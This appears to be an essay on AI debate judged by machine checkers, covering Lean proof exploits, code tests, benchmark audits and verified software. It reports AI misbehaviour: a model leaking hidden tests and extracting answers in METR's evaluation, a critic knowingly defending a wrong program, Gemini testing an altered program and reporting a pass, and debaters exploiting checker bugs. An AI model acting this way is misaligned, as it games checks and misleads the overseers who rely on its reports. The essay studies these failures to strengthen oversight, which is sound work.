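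The optimist, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more bugs and more cheating. But he thinks experts who suspect a proof can find the trick quickly. Comparator's exported file contains no runnable code, so they can load it safely and examine it in many ways. A definition that gets past the kernel may fail other checks. For example, Lean's frontend rejects the invalid Collatz definition when it is written as ordinary source code, and a script could run this test on every definition in a proof. Code that bypasses the frontend also needs unusual commands, which investigators can often find with a text search.

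The Collatz proof itself supports the optimist. Even the pessimist says that everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. The optimist worries most about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since models can now write 100 million lines of Lean.

Inspection works best when people already have a reason to be suspicious. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts immediately, but a training run could produce millions of proofs of unremarkable lemmas that no expert ever reads. An exploit that experts could catch in the disproof could therefore still go unnoticed in training.

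### Why a debater is harder on a checker

Mathematicians usually want the theorems they prove in Lean to be true, and would be embarrassed by a false one. They also write ordinary source code, which can't trigger the three faults that Selsam reported. Lean is therefore reliable for them in practice.

A debater trained to win gets the same reward for a valid proof as for a false one that the checker accepts. If it stumbles on a soundness bug in only one of every million debates, the chance that it finds at least one over ten million training debates is more than 99.99%. Training then reinforces exploiting the bug. A human judge's mistake about one question usually helps a debater only on similar questions, but a proof of `False` wins any debate that ends in a proof check.

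Lean users were discussing this risk in October 2025, nine months before Kumar published his disproof. In one conversation (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Comparator's developer said that the tool was designed with attacks in mind that were still only theoretical, but that nobody else had stress-tested it.

A debate has an advantage over a checker alone because Bob earns a reward for exposing Alice's false proof. He can run it through other checkers, test each definition in the frontend and look for suspicious commands. If he can prove the opposite of her claim, he can combine the two proofs into a proof of `False`. Nobody can do this for the Collatz conjecture, so he would have to isolate the trick, as Gopinathan did. If the kernel accepts a proof of `False`, the judge can see that something is wrong without understanding the kernel.

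But a proof of `False` doesn't show that Alice used the bug. A dishonest Bob could find such a proof and use it to discredit her valid one. The judge should therefore have the checker repaired and run Alice's proof again. If she relied on the bug, the repaired checker will reject her proof, and Bob should win. If her proof still passes, Bob has found a real bug but hasn't refuted her claim. He might deserve a separate reward for finding it, since otherwise he would have a reason to save the bug for a debate he could use it to win.

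## Debates over code that end in a test run

In arguments about software, people run tests more often than they write formal proofs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) has models argue about programs before a weaker model that acts as judge. In several of the transcripts, the dispute depends on what a program prints for one input, and the judge has to work that out without running the program.

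### Judges that traced code by hand

The study's 976 code problems come from programming contests. For each one, a model called the proposer writes a Python program. A second model, the critic, reads the program and says whether it agrees that the program is correct. The two then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges the program. Hidden tests determine whether the judge was right.

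The critic can agree with the proposer, and both can win if the program is correct, so this setup is closer to a code review than to a debate between opposing sides. Elasky and colleagues compare it with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its program without a critic.

The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct programs and one for wrong programs. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right with the share of programs of that kind that the judge identifies. If 74% of the programs are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.42.

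The study also used 120 logic puzzles. The last column of the table gives the change in macro-F1, in hundredths, when a critic takes part:

| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
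| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

The critic helped in both pairings that were not on code, but in only one of the three on code; the other two gave null results. The gain on code also depends on the set-up. It fell to 7.3 with simpler instructions for the judge, because these improved the judge's performance without a critic. It fell to 3.3 with a judge as strong as the debaters, and to 1.9 with both changes, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

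On code, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong programs. These approvals fell from 16.0% of all cases to 8.7%. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.833 with them and 0.846 when it saw only the program and the critic's first statement. This makes sense if the useful part of a critique is a specific input that breaks the program, because more speeches don't make that input more convincing. Elasky and colleagues tested only models that were already trained, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

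The judge didn't run any code. It was told to trace the program step by step on at least one example, and Elasky and colleagues warn that a false trace can look persuasive to a judge that isn't executing the program. Even in the best code pairing, the judge was wrong about 12.1% of the programs after a full debate. Running the hidden tests would have given the study's correct verdict every time, so the judge's errors on code measure the accuracy a debate loses when nobody runs the program. Elasky and colleagues left the tests out because they are interested in fields such as research planning, where no such tests exist.

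They also suggest that the two null results arose because the critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling correct programs from wrong ones, and the judge often repeated the critic's claims without checking them. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Claude Opus labelled these transcripts and no person checked its labels, but the drop is large. Running the program on the critic's input would check the claim every time.

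### A failing input that the critic decided to hide

In one of the contest problems, the program is given two numbers, n and s, and must find a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

The only tree with two nodes is a root with one child. Its subtree sizes are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, so the right answer for n = 2 and s = 2 is "No". The proposer's program prints "Yes" and the two-node tree. It rejects s only when s is smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum for n nodes is 2n − 1.

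The critic tried exactly this input in its first statement. It correctly worked out that the program prints "Yes", but assumed that "Yes" was the right answer and recorded a pass. It noticed the mistake while preparing its next speech, but decided to keep defending the program because its instructions were to present its position as correct throughout. In that speech, it called the program correct for all valid inputs.

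The transcript includes the critic's reasoning, and the proposer evidently saw it, since its reply dismisses the input `2 2` as an extreme case. According to Elasky and colleagues, the judge then worked out the true minimum, traced a new input of its own and rejected the program. If the critic had kept its reasoning private, both debaters would have told the judge that the program was correct.

With a test run, the judge wouldn't need to understand the algorithm. The computer runs the program on `2 2`, and a few more lines of code add up the subtree sizes in the printed tree. The sum is 3, but the input specifies 2, so the program is wrong. A debate could also let Bob submit a failing input at any time, whatever he said earlier, and reward him for it, so that he would have no reason to hide one.

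Test runs also protect correct programs from false objections. In a debate about a problem called The Tournament, the critic claimed that a correct program printed −1 on the first example instead of 3. The critic had skipped a line that updates a counter, and it repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed this out. Running the program once would have printed 3 and ended the argument. Across the three code pairings, critics objected to between 4% and 16% of the correct programs, and most of the objections that Elasky and colleagues reviewed rested on a false trace.

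Judges made up errors as well. In another debate, both models defended a correct program, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that an `if` statement on the line above prevents. The judge supported this verdict with two contradictory traces of the same example.

### What 300 passing tests are worth

Passing runs can't prove that a program is always correct, but they can limit how often it fails. Suppose it fails on a share p of all inputs, and someone draws 300 inputs at random. The chance that all 300 pass is

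(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent random tests. So if all 300 tests pass, the failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, n passes and no failures give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes about 3 million tests.

The limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. Alice's midpoint function fails only when the sum of its two positions overflows. It passes every test that draws positions from lists of up to a million entries, but fails about half the tests that draw both positions from the whole range of non-negative 32-bit integers. Both results are accurate, but someone has to decide which range matters for the program's users.

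Random tests are also bad at finding rare faults. The tree program wrongly prints "Yes" whenever s lies between n and 2n − 2. The problem allows n up to 100,000 and s up to 10 billion. If a tester draws both at random, about one test in 200,000 triggers this fault, so 300 random tests would miss it 99.85% of the time. The critic found the failing input within its first five tries because it deliberately looked at the smallest tree allowed.

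A critic can do much better than random sampling by reading the program to decide where to look. The condition `s < n` is a reason to try values of s just above n, and a sum of two large integers is a reason to try the largest ones. Bob can also run the program on millions of inputs before the debate and bring only the one that fails. The judge doesn't need to know how he found it, since the computer checks the input the same way regardless.

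Random tests remain useful for faults that nobody thinks to look for. The tree program has a second fault in how it numbers the nodes. For n = 3 and s = 6, it prints a tree in which node 3 is its own parent. This fault affects many larger trees too, so random tests would probably find it quickly.

If Bob searches hard and finds nothing, that is evidence for Alice, but no formula like 3/n gives its weight, which depends on how good Bob is and how much he wants to win. In the study's code pairings, critics approved between 27% and 53% of the wrong programs. These critics traced the code by hand, so a critic able to run code might miss far fewer.

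### Who decides what the output should have been

A test needs a source for its expected output, and that source can be wrong. In the tree debate, the critic had the right input and the right trace but recorded a pass because it expected the wrong answer.

A second debate from the study went wrong in a similar way. The problem, from the programming contest site Codeforces, concerns the disc of all square-grid points within distance n of the origin. The task is to find the smallest number of grid points one must block so that nobody can walk from inside the disc to outside it, moving to a horizontal or vertical neighbour at each step. The problem statement gives the answers 4, 8 and 16 for n = 1, 2 and 3.

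The proposer's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies it by 4, with a special case that prints 1 for n = 0. Its output matches all three examples, but the program is wrong. The critic rejected it for a bad reason, claiming that it only multiplies n by 4 and so prints 12 for n = 3 and 0 for n = 0. Running the program on these inputs would have printed 16 and 1, which are both correct. The judge noticed the critic's misreading and approved the program with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues blame the judge for imagining the special case for n = 0, but the code in their full transcript contains it.

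Running the program on the critic's inputs would have refuted the critic's objection, even though the program was wrong. A judge that treats a refuted objection as proof of correctness will approve wrong programs whenever the critic argues badly.

The smallest input on which the program fails is n = 4, where it prints 16 and the right answer is 20. The judge's own table also included a failing test, n = 10. The judge correctly worked out that the program prints 64, but marked this as correct when the right answer is 56. It had taken the expected output from the proposer's formula, so the test could not reveal an error in that formula.

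One remedy is a reference solution, a second program that everyone trusts. *CF 392A Blocked Points*, a contestant's blog post, contains a program that finds the points along the edge of the disc one by one and outputs 20 for n = 4 and 56 for n = 10. A computer can compare two programs on any number of inputs, but when they differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is right. A slow, simple reference is easier to trust, and it only has to handle small inputs, where many faults already appear.

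Bob can also show that an output is wrong without knowing the right one. To refute 16 for n = 4, he can list pairs of neighbouring points, each with one point inside the disc and one outside, such that no point appears twice. Every pair needs at least one blocked point, since otherwise someone could step across. Five such pairs are

(0,4)–(0,5), (1,3)–(1,4), (2,3)–(2,4), (3,2)–(4,2), (3,1)–(4,1)

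and turning them around the origin by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives 15 more. The 20 pairs show that at least 20 blocked points are necessary, so 16 must be wrong. A short program can check the distances and look for repeated points. The judge only has to accept that each pair needs a blocked point of its own.

Checks of this kind usually cover only part of the task. Adding up the subtree sizes catches a tree with the wrong total, but not a program that prints "No" when a tree exists. The contest also requires that no node have more children than necessary, and the sum doesn't test that either.

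When a task description has more than one reasonable reading, a person has to decide what it means. Elasky and colleagues found many such cases in BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks with tests. Language models reviewed every task and found at least one problem in 646 (57%), most often an ambiguous description. One task is to produce a series of dates whose length matches the number of days in a range that includes both ends. For 1 to 10 January, the natural reading gives ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that return ten dates, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

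Faulty tests can make a judge seem less accurate than it is. In an earlier experiment with the uncorrected tasks, the false-positive rate (the share of programs failing the tests that judges approved) was 90% after a debate and 30% when judges saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues attribute the increase to faulty descriptions and tests.

They then changed the description or the tests of 768 tasks and discarded any new test that the task's reference solution failed. This prevents a repaired test from rejecting a solution known to work, but it also treats the reference solution as the correct interpretation of the task. In the date task, they resolved the conflict by changing the description to match the test, but a person who wanted ten dates would have changed the test instead.

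Two honest debaters could also run the same test on the same program and get different results if their environments differ. Some BigCodeBench tests contact web addresses, one of which no longer works, and another test rejects every correct program under certain versions of a plotting library on a Mac. Both sides therefore have to agree on the machine, the software versions and any outside data before a debate begins, just as the parties to a bisection agree on the program and its input.

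A debate over code also needs tests, and a model can write some of them. A language model generated the hidden tests for the 976 contest problems. Elasky and colleagues report that these tests accept more correct programs and fewer wrong ones than the original collection's tests. Unlike that model, though, a debater would have something to gain from an unfair test.

### Two audits of tests that people trusted

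OpenAI's audits of two widely used benchmarks indicate how often tests are wrong even after experts have checked them. In both benchmarks, a model gets the code of an open-source project and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the project's history.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks kept from a set of 1,699 after three software engineers reviewed each one in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of these 500 were still faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit in July, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

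| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks selected for close review | 138 that the model o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Faulty tasks | 82 | 200 according to AI agents supervised by a researcher, 249 according to engineers |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of all tasks | at least 16% | at least 27% or 34% |

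The 59.4% is the error rate for the 138 tasks OpenAI picked, not for the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked them because a strong model kept failing them, and a faulty test is one reason a model would. If all the other tasks were sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%. The actual rate is probably higher, because a model easily passes tests that are too lenient, so the selection would rarely include them.

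The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was tests that require one specific implementation. One task is to add support for type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three.

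The July audit also looked for lenient tests. Engineers considered these the main problem in 9.4% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, but the AI agents did so in only 4.1%. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, so checking the tests took a lot of human work, even though the tests were supposed to make human judgment unnecessary.

Some models have passed tests that a correct solution would normally fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate equals about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers', so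 the model must have passed at least 56 faulty tasks by the first count or 105 by the second. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and memory or lucky guesses would explain others.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks grade, so it has an interest in blaming failures on the tests. But it published examples that outsiders can check, and the `get_annotation` test is plainly unfair.

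A benchmark offers no way to appeal against an unfair test, but in a debate Alice could object that the task description never mentions `get_annotation`. A text search would confirm this, and the judge would then decide whether a good programmer should have known to use the name anyway. Letting the debaters dispute the test result would protect Alice from unfair tests but bring back a human query. Bob could also challenge a lenient test by writing an incomplete solution that passes it.

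### Passing the tests by reading the answers

A program can also pass a fair test without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR calls an attempt cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how these attempts count:

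| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, even though all three rows use the same attempts by the model. The computer recorded which attempts passed, but people had to decide which passes deserved credit. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

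An AI debate trained on test results would reward the same behaviour unless Bob can expose it, which he has a good chance of doing if he can read Alice's program. Code that opens the test files is usually easy to point out, and the judge can confirm it by running the program on a computer where those files don't exist. Deciding whether Alice's method is cheating can still require judgment, because looking up an answer in the project's documentation might be fine in one task and forbidden in another.

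Alice should also have to submit her program before the computer or Bob chooses the 300 test inputs. If she knows the inputs in advance, she can submit a program that stores the 300 expected outputs and returns nonsense for everything else. That program passes every test, but the 1% limit on its failure rate no longer holds, because the calculation behind the limit assumes that the tester draws the inputs independently of the program.

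## A verified compression library with bugs its proof did not cover

Alice can't pass a proof check by storing the answers to 300 tests, because a proof about a program covers every input, though only for the properties that somebody wrote down. In early 2026, AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip and proved that decompressing a file it had compressed returns the original data. Within weeks, a 156-byte file crashed it. Nobody debated lean-zip before a judge, but a debater who offered its proof as evidence would face the objections below.

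### What the agents proved

Many programs compress data with zlib, a library written in C. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with little guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved theorems about it. According to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), the conversion took about a week and the proof runs to 32,000 lines. The main theorem covers every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB, about a billion bytes) and every compression setting s from 0 to 255. For all of these it states that

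decompress(compress(d, s)) = ok d

The "ok" means decompression succeeds instead of reporting an error, and the d after it means the result is exactly the original data. Testing can't establish this, since even a sequence of 100 bytes has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values.

The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof, not from the zlib format. De Moura explains that the proof needed some limit, and Claude chose one that worked. In a later version of the theorem, which Lean's developers presented in June, the caller sets the limit.

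The theorem is narrower than the claim that the library works. It would still hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, without compressing anything. It also covers only data that `compress` has produced, which leaves out damaged and malicious files.

### Two bugs and one small file

In April, Kiran Gopinathan, who later isolated the Collatz bug, set another Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports the results. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 106 million times.

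The first bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads ZIP files. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and the parser tried to read that much data without first comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose recorded data size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program by making it request more memory than the computer had. The `unzip` program checks the number first. Lean-zip had no theorems about the archive parser, so the bug did not violate any specification.

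The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and belongs to the trusted base. Before reserving memory for a sequence of bytes, the runtime added 24 to the requested size. If a file specified a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest a 64-bit number can hold, the sum wrapped around to 23, much as the sum in Alice's midpoint function wraps around to a negative number. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and copied in more data than would fit. This kind of error, a heap buffer overflow, can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

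Release notes from Lean (2026) record a fix on 14 April that makes the runtime report an out-of-memory error. This prevents the corruption, but the parser must still check the size to reject the file properly. If someone had specified and proved that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains, this file could not have triggered either bug.

In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), the commenter ctmnt objected to the title because Gopinathan had found no errors in the proven code. The objection is correct, and the blog post also describes both bugs as outside what the proofs cover. The round-trip theorem remains true. But anyone who opens a stranger's ZIP file also runs the parser and the runtime, and an attacker can target whichever part nobody has verified. Alice therefore wins if the leaf claim is that decompression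 reverses compression, but loses if it is that lean-zip can safely open any file.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, which Gopinathan considers remarkable. This is little evidence of the theorems' value, because the round-trip theorem isn't about memory. Lean also manages memory automatically, so even unverified Lean code should rarely have such errors. The Claude agent, which didn't know about the proofs, credited Lean's type system.

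The fuzzers found the two bugs because they ran the whole program, including the runtime, and could detect a crash without a specification. They would have been less useful on a program that returned the wrong data without crashing, unless someone had specified what output to expect.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the judge wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. Alice could submit this:

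```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

Her program returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts the proof. A single test on the list 3, 1, 2, 1 would show that the program is wrong.

The output must also be a rearrangement of the input, which means that each value occurs equally often in both. Requiring only the same length would allow four zeros, which are also in order, and requiring only the same values would allow 1, 2, 3, which is missing one of the 1s. Being in order and being a rearrangement together leave only 1, 1, 2, 3, and they determine the output for every other list of numbers too.

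The two properties don't determine how long the program takes. It could satisfy both by trying every rearrangement until it found one in order, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. The properties also don't fully determine the output when the program sorts customer orders by date. A shop may need orders from the same day to stay in their original sequence, and neither property guarantees that.

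De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then proving that the fast program always returns the same output. Such a proof would rule out the empty list without anyone having to think of requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input, though it still wouldn't limit the running time.

De Moura also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". Barring kernel faults, that is true of the theorem, but Alice's empty list games the specification. Dougherty and von Hippel, two specialists in formal verification, argue that people can do careless work in formal languages, as in any other. They gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate mistake and asked it to write a test of a general property. Gemini wrote the test, but it also corrected the program and ran the test on the corrected version. It accurately reported a pass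 for the version it tested, but they had asked about the original program.

Dougherty and von Hippel expect models that write proofs to do what Gemini did when it ran this test. A model might find a program too complicated to verify, write a simpler one, and prove that correct instead. The bugs may have been in the complicated parts it left out. They also warn that a badly chosen definition can make a theorem trivial, and that including the compiler or the chip in a theorem makes its statement much longer, so people have more to review. They still favour proofs for AI security, but think much of the remaining work is finding out what people want and checking that the specification expresses it.

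Software can catch the simplest substitutions. During training in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the model must return the specification it received, and software compares it with the original to detect any clause the model weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. In a debate about an existing program, the software would also have to compare the program with its original, because Gemini changed the program.

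### Software whose purpose stays the same

Proving code correct is most worthwhile when its specification stays the same for years. Compression formats and cryptographic functions, for example, have published standards. A compiler must preserve the meaning of the programs it translates, and an access system must allow exactly the requests its rules permit. De Moura acknowledges that zlib, with its clear standard, is simpler than a database or a distributed system.

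Microsoft's core cryptographic library, SymCrypt, is a current industrial example. According to the June presentation by Lean's developers, Microsoft has rewritten it in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean for verification. Programmers keep optimising the code for particular processors, and the proofs have to be updated after each rewrite. The specification can stay the same because the functions must still compute the same results.

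User interfaces have no comparable standard. A company could prove that one click on a button sends exactly one order, but not that customers understand what the button does. When a product's aims change, an existing proof may cover behavior the company no longer wants. ImperialViolet's *zstd lean* (2026), about a decompressor for the Zstandard format, suggests that models could do much of the work of repairing proofs after code changes. Updating a proof would then take people less work, but the company would still have to decide what to prove.

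### How well models write specifications and proofs

Recent benchmarks measure whether models can write a verified program for a given specification, and whether they can write the specification themselves. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications for Lean, Dafny and Verus. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, and Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used problems from programming contests. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents the specifications for 43 whole code repositories. For the three benchmarks from 2026, the table shows the best model's result on each task:

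| Benchmark | Model receives | Model writes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | specification | program and proof | 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus, 82% in Dafny |
| Xie and colleagues | problem in English | program | 97.5% |
| | problem in English | specification | 57.2% |
| | specification and program | proof | 13.8% |
| | problem in English | all three | 6.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | problem in English | specification | 77.8% |
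| Ye and colleagues (Vero) | specifications for a repository | all programs and proofs | 27 of 43 repositories |

The scores for proofs were low partly because Xie and colleagues allowed only one attempt. When the best model could revise a failed proof up to ten times using the verifier's error messages, it succeeded on 48.5% of a sample of 200 problems. Such scores also go out of date quickly. Bursuc and colleagues report that success at pure Dafny verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

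The specification scores matter more for a debate. If a model fails to find a proof, the verifier rejects its attempt and nobody is misled, but the verifier can accept a valid proof that a program meets a wrong specification. In Xie and colleagues' study, the same model wrote a correct program for almost every problem but a correct specification for just over half. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), which tests models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, also finds that specification quality limits overall success.

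Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the errors with the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the leftmost 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only that the position contain a 20 also accepts position 3. Other faulty specifications allow unsorted lists or reject the correct answer when the number is missing. To find these errors, they turned each specification into a program and ran it on correct and incorrect examples. A model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures these runs caught.

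Experts also miss errors in specifications. After human review, Xie and colleagues tested the specifications in their own benchmark on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that accepted at least one. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. Its specification accepted −9 and −8.

The published scores may be too high. When *VeriScale* (2026) made the tests in another benchmark harder, GPT-5.5's score for specifications fell by 24% of its earlier value, compared with 11% for code.

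A verifier's acceptance is even weaker evidence when the specification doesn't constrain the program's output. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for generating code through Dafny. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no requirement on their output. The system's instructions didn't call for any, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the way researchers report verification rather than the system. In their own system, every program has to satisfy a separate specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. Some of those tests may be wrong, but weak specifications are a likely cause of the failures.

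### What Bob can contest after a valid proof

Suppose Alice claims that lean-zip can safely open files from strangers and offers the round-trip theorem as evidence. Bob accepts the proof and submits the 156-byte file. The judge's computer runs lean-zip on it, and the program crashes. The judge then decides whether a program that crashes on such a file can still count as safe.

When Bob has no input that breaks Alice's program, he can challenge the specification through its consequences, as with the Navier–Stokes definitions. Here he would show a bad program that provably satisfies the same specification, such as a `compress` function that never makes its input smaller. If the judge finds this program unacceptable, Alice's proof doesn't establish her claim, although her own program may be good. She can then add the missing property to the specification and prove that her program has it.

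Agents working on Vero produced programs of this kind without an opponent. In five cases, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The replacements satisfied all 250 specifications, but the agents could prove only 201 of them for the original algorithms. Ye and colleagues consider the new programs correct but less efficient.

Vero also lets agents contest a specification by proving that no program could satisfy it, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs revealed several errors in the benchmark that human reviewers had missed. They can't reveal a missing property, though, because leaving one out only makes a specification easier to satisfy.

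Assumptions about the environment are harder to find when they don't appear in the theorem. Anyone who reads lean-zip's theorem can see the 1 GiB limit, and Bob can ask whether users have larger files. But readers can't see there that the computer needs enough memory and a working runtime. De Moura gives an example from cryptography, where a program returns the right output but takes slightly longer for some secret keys, so an attacker who measures the time may learn something about the key. A proof about the output can't exclude this, though a proof about timing could. The timing proof would rely on a model of the hardware, and Bob could dispute whether the real chip behaves like the model.

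A machine can settle some of these disputes. A one-line command shows whether the installed version of Lean includes the April fix. But someone who knows the installation has to judge whether an attacker can time the program's responses, because that depends on where the computer is and who can connect to it.

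## Proofs written in prose and checked step by step by a model

Lean could check the theorem about lean-zip because Claude wrote both the program and its proof in Lean. Most mathematical proofs, including many that language models write, are in prose. Two debaters can still narrow a dispute about such a proof to one small step, but Lean's kernel can't check a step written in prose. If no person judges that leaf claim, a model has to.

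### What a full translation costs

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* why people don't simply translate these proofs into Lean. Formal libraries lack many concepts that current research uses, and translating a research result can take experts months or years, even with a lot of help from AI. Translation can be much faster, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but OpenAI has far more computing power than most people who need a proof checked.

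Without a translation into a formal language, nothing guarantees that every step follows from the rules. A prose step can have two readings or depend on an unstated assumption, and a model that grades the proof may miss either problem. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Barkallah and colleagues cite a result from the same year, by Luong and colleagues, in which it was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs. Newer models may do better.

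### A short proof with a gap

Suppose Alice claims that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p greater than 2. She offers this proof:

> p is odd, so p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. One of the three numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3. It can't be p, because p is prime, so the product of the other two is a multiple of 3. A multiple of both 8 and 3 is a multiple of 24, and (p − 1)(p + 1) = p² − 1.

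The claim is false for p = 3, since 3² − 1 = 8. The proof doesn't account for 3 being both a prime and a multiple of 3.

In Pseudo-Formalization, which Barkallah and colleagues first published in May 2026, a model rewrites a proof as separate parts. Each part has premises, a conclusion and a proof, all in ordinary language. Alice's proof could become:

| Part | Premise | Conclusion | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
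| Proposition 1 | p is a prime greater than 2 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 8 | |
| Proposition 2 | p is a prime greater than 2 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 3 | |
| Theorem | p is a prime greater than 2 | p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 | Propositions 1 and 2 |

A model then checks each part in a separate call. For the theorem, it receives the statements of the two propositions without their proofs and assumes they are true. The theorem follows from them, so this part passes. For Proposition 2, the model has only a premise, a conclusion and two sentences of proof to check, and it should find that 3 satisfies the premise. If every part is short and relies on few others, the amount of text in each call doesn't grow with the length of the proof, which helps because models tend to do worse on long inputs.

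Barkallah and colleagues show the method catching a similar gap in a model's solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. The solution had shown that a set S can't contain both a nonzero number and its negative, but a later part wrongly took this to mean that all nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The checking model flagged this step because S could still contain 2 and −3.

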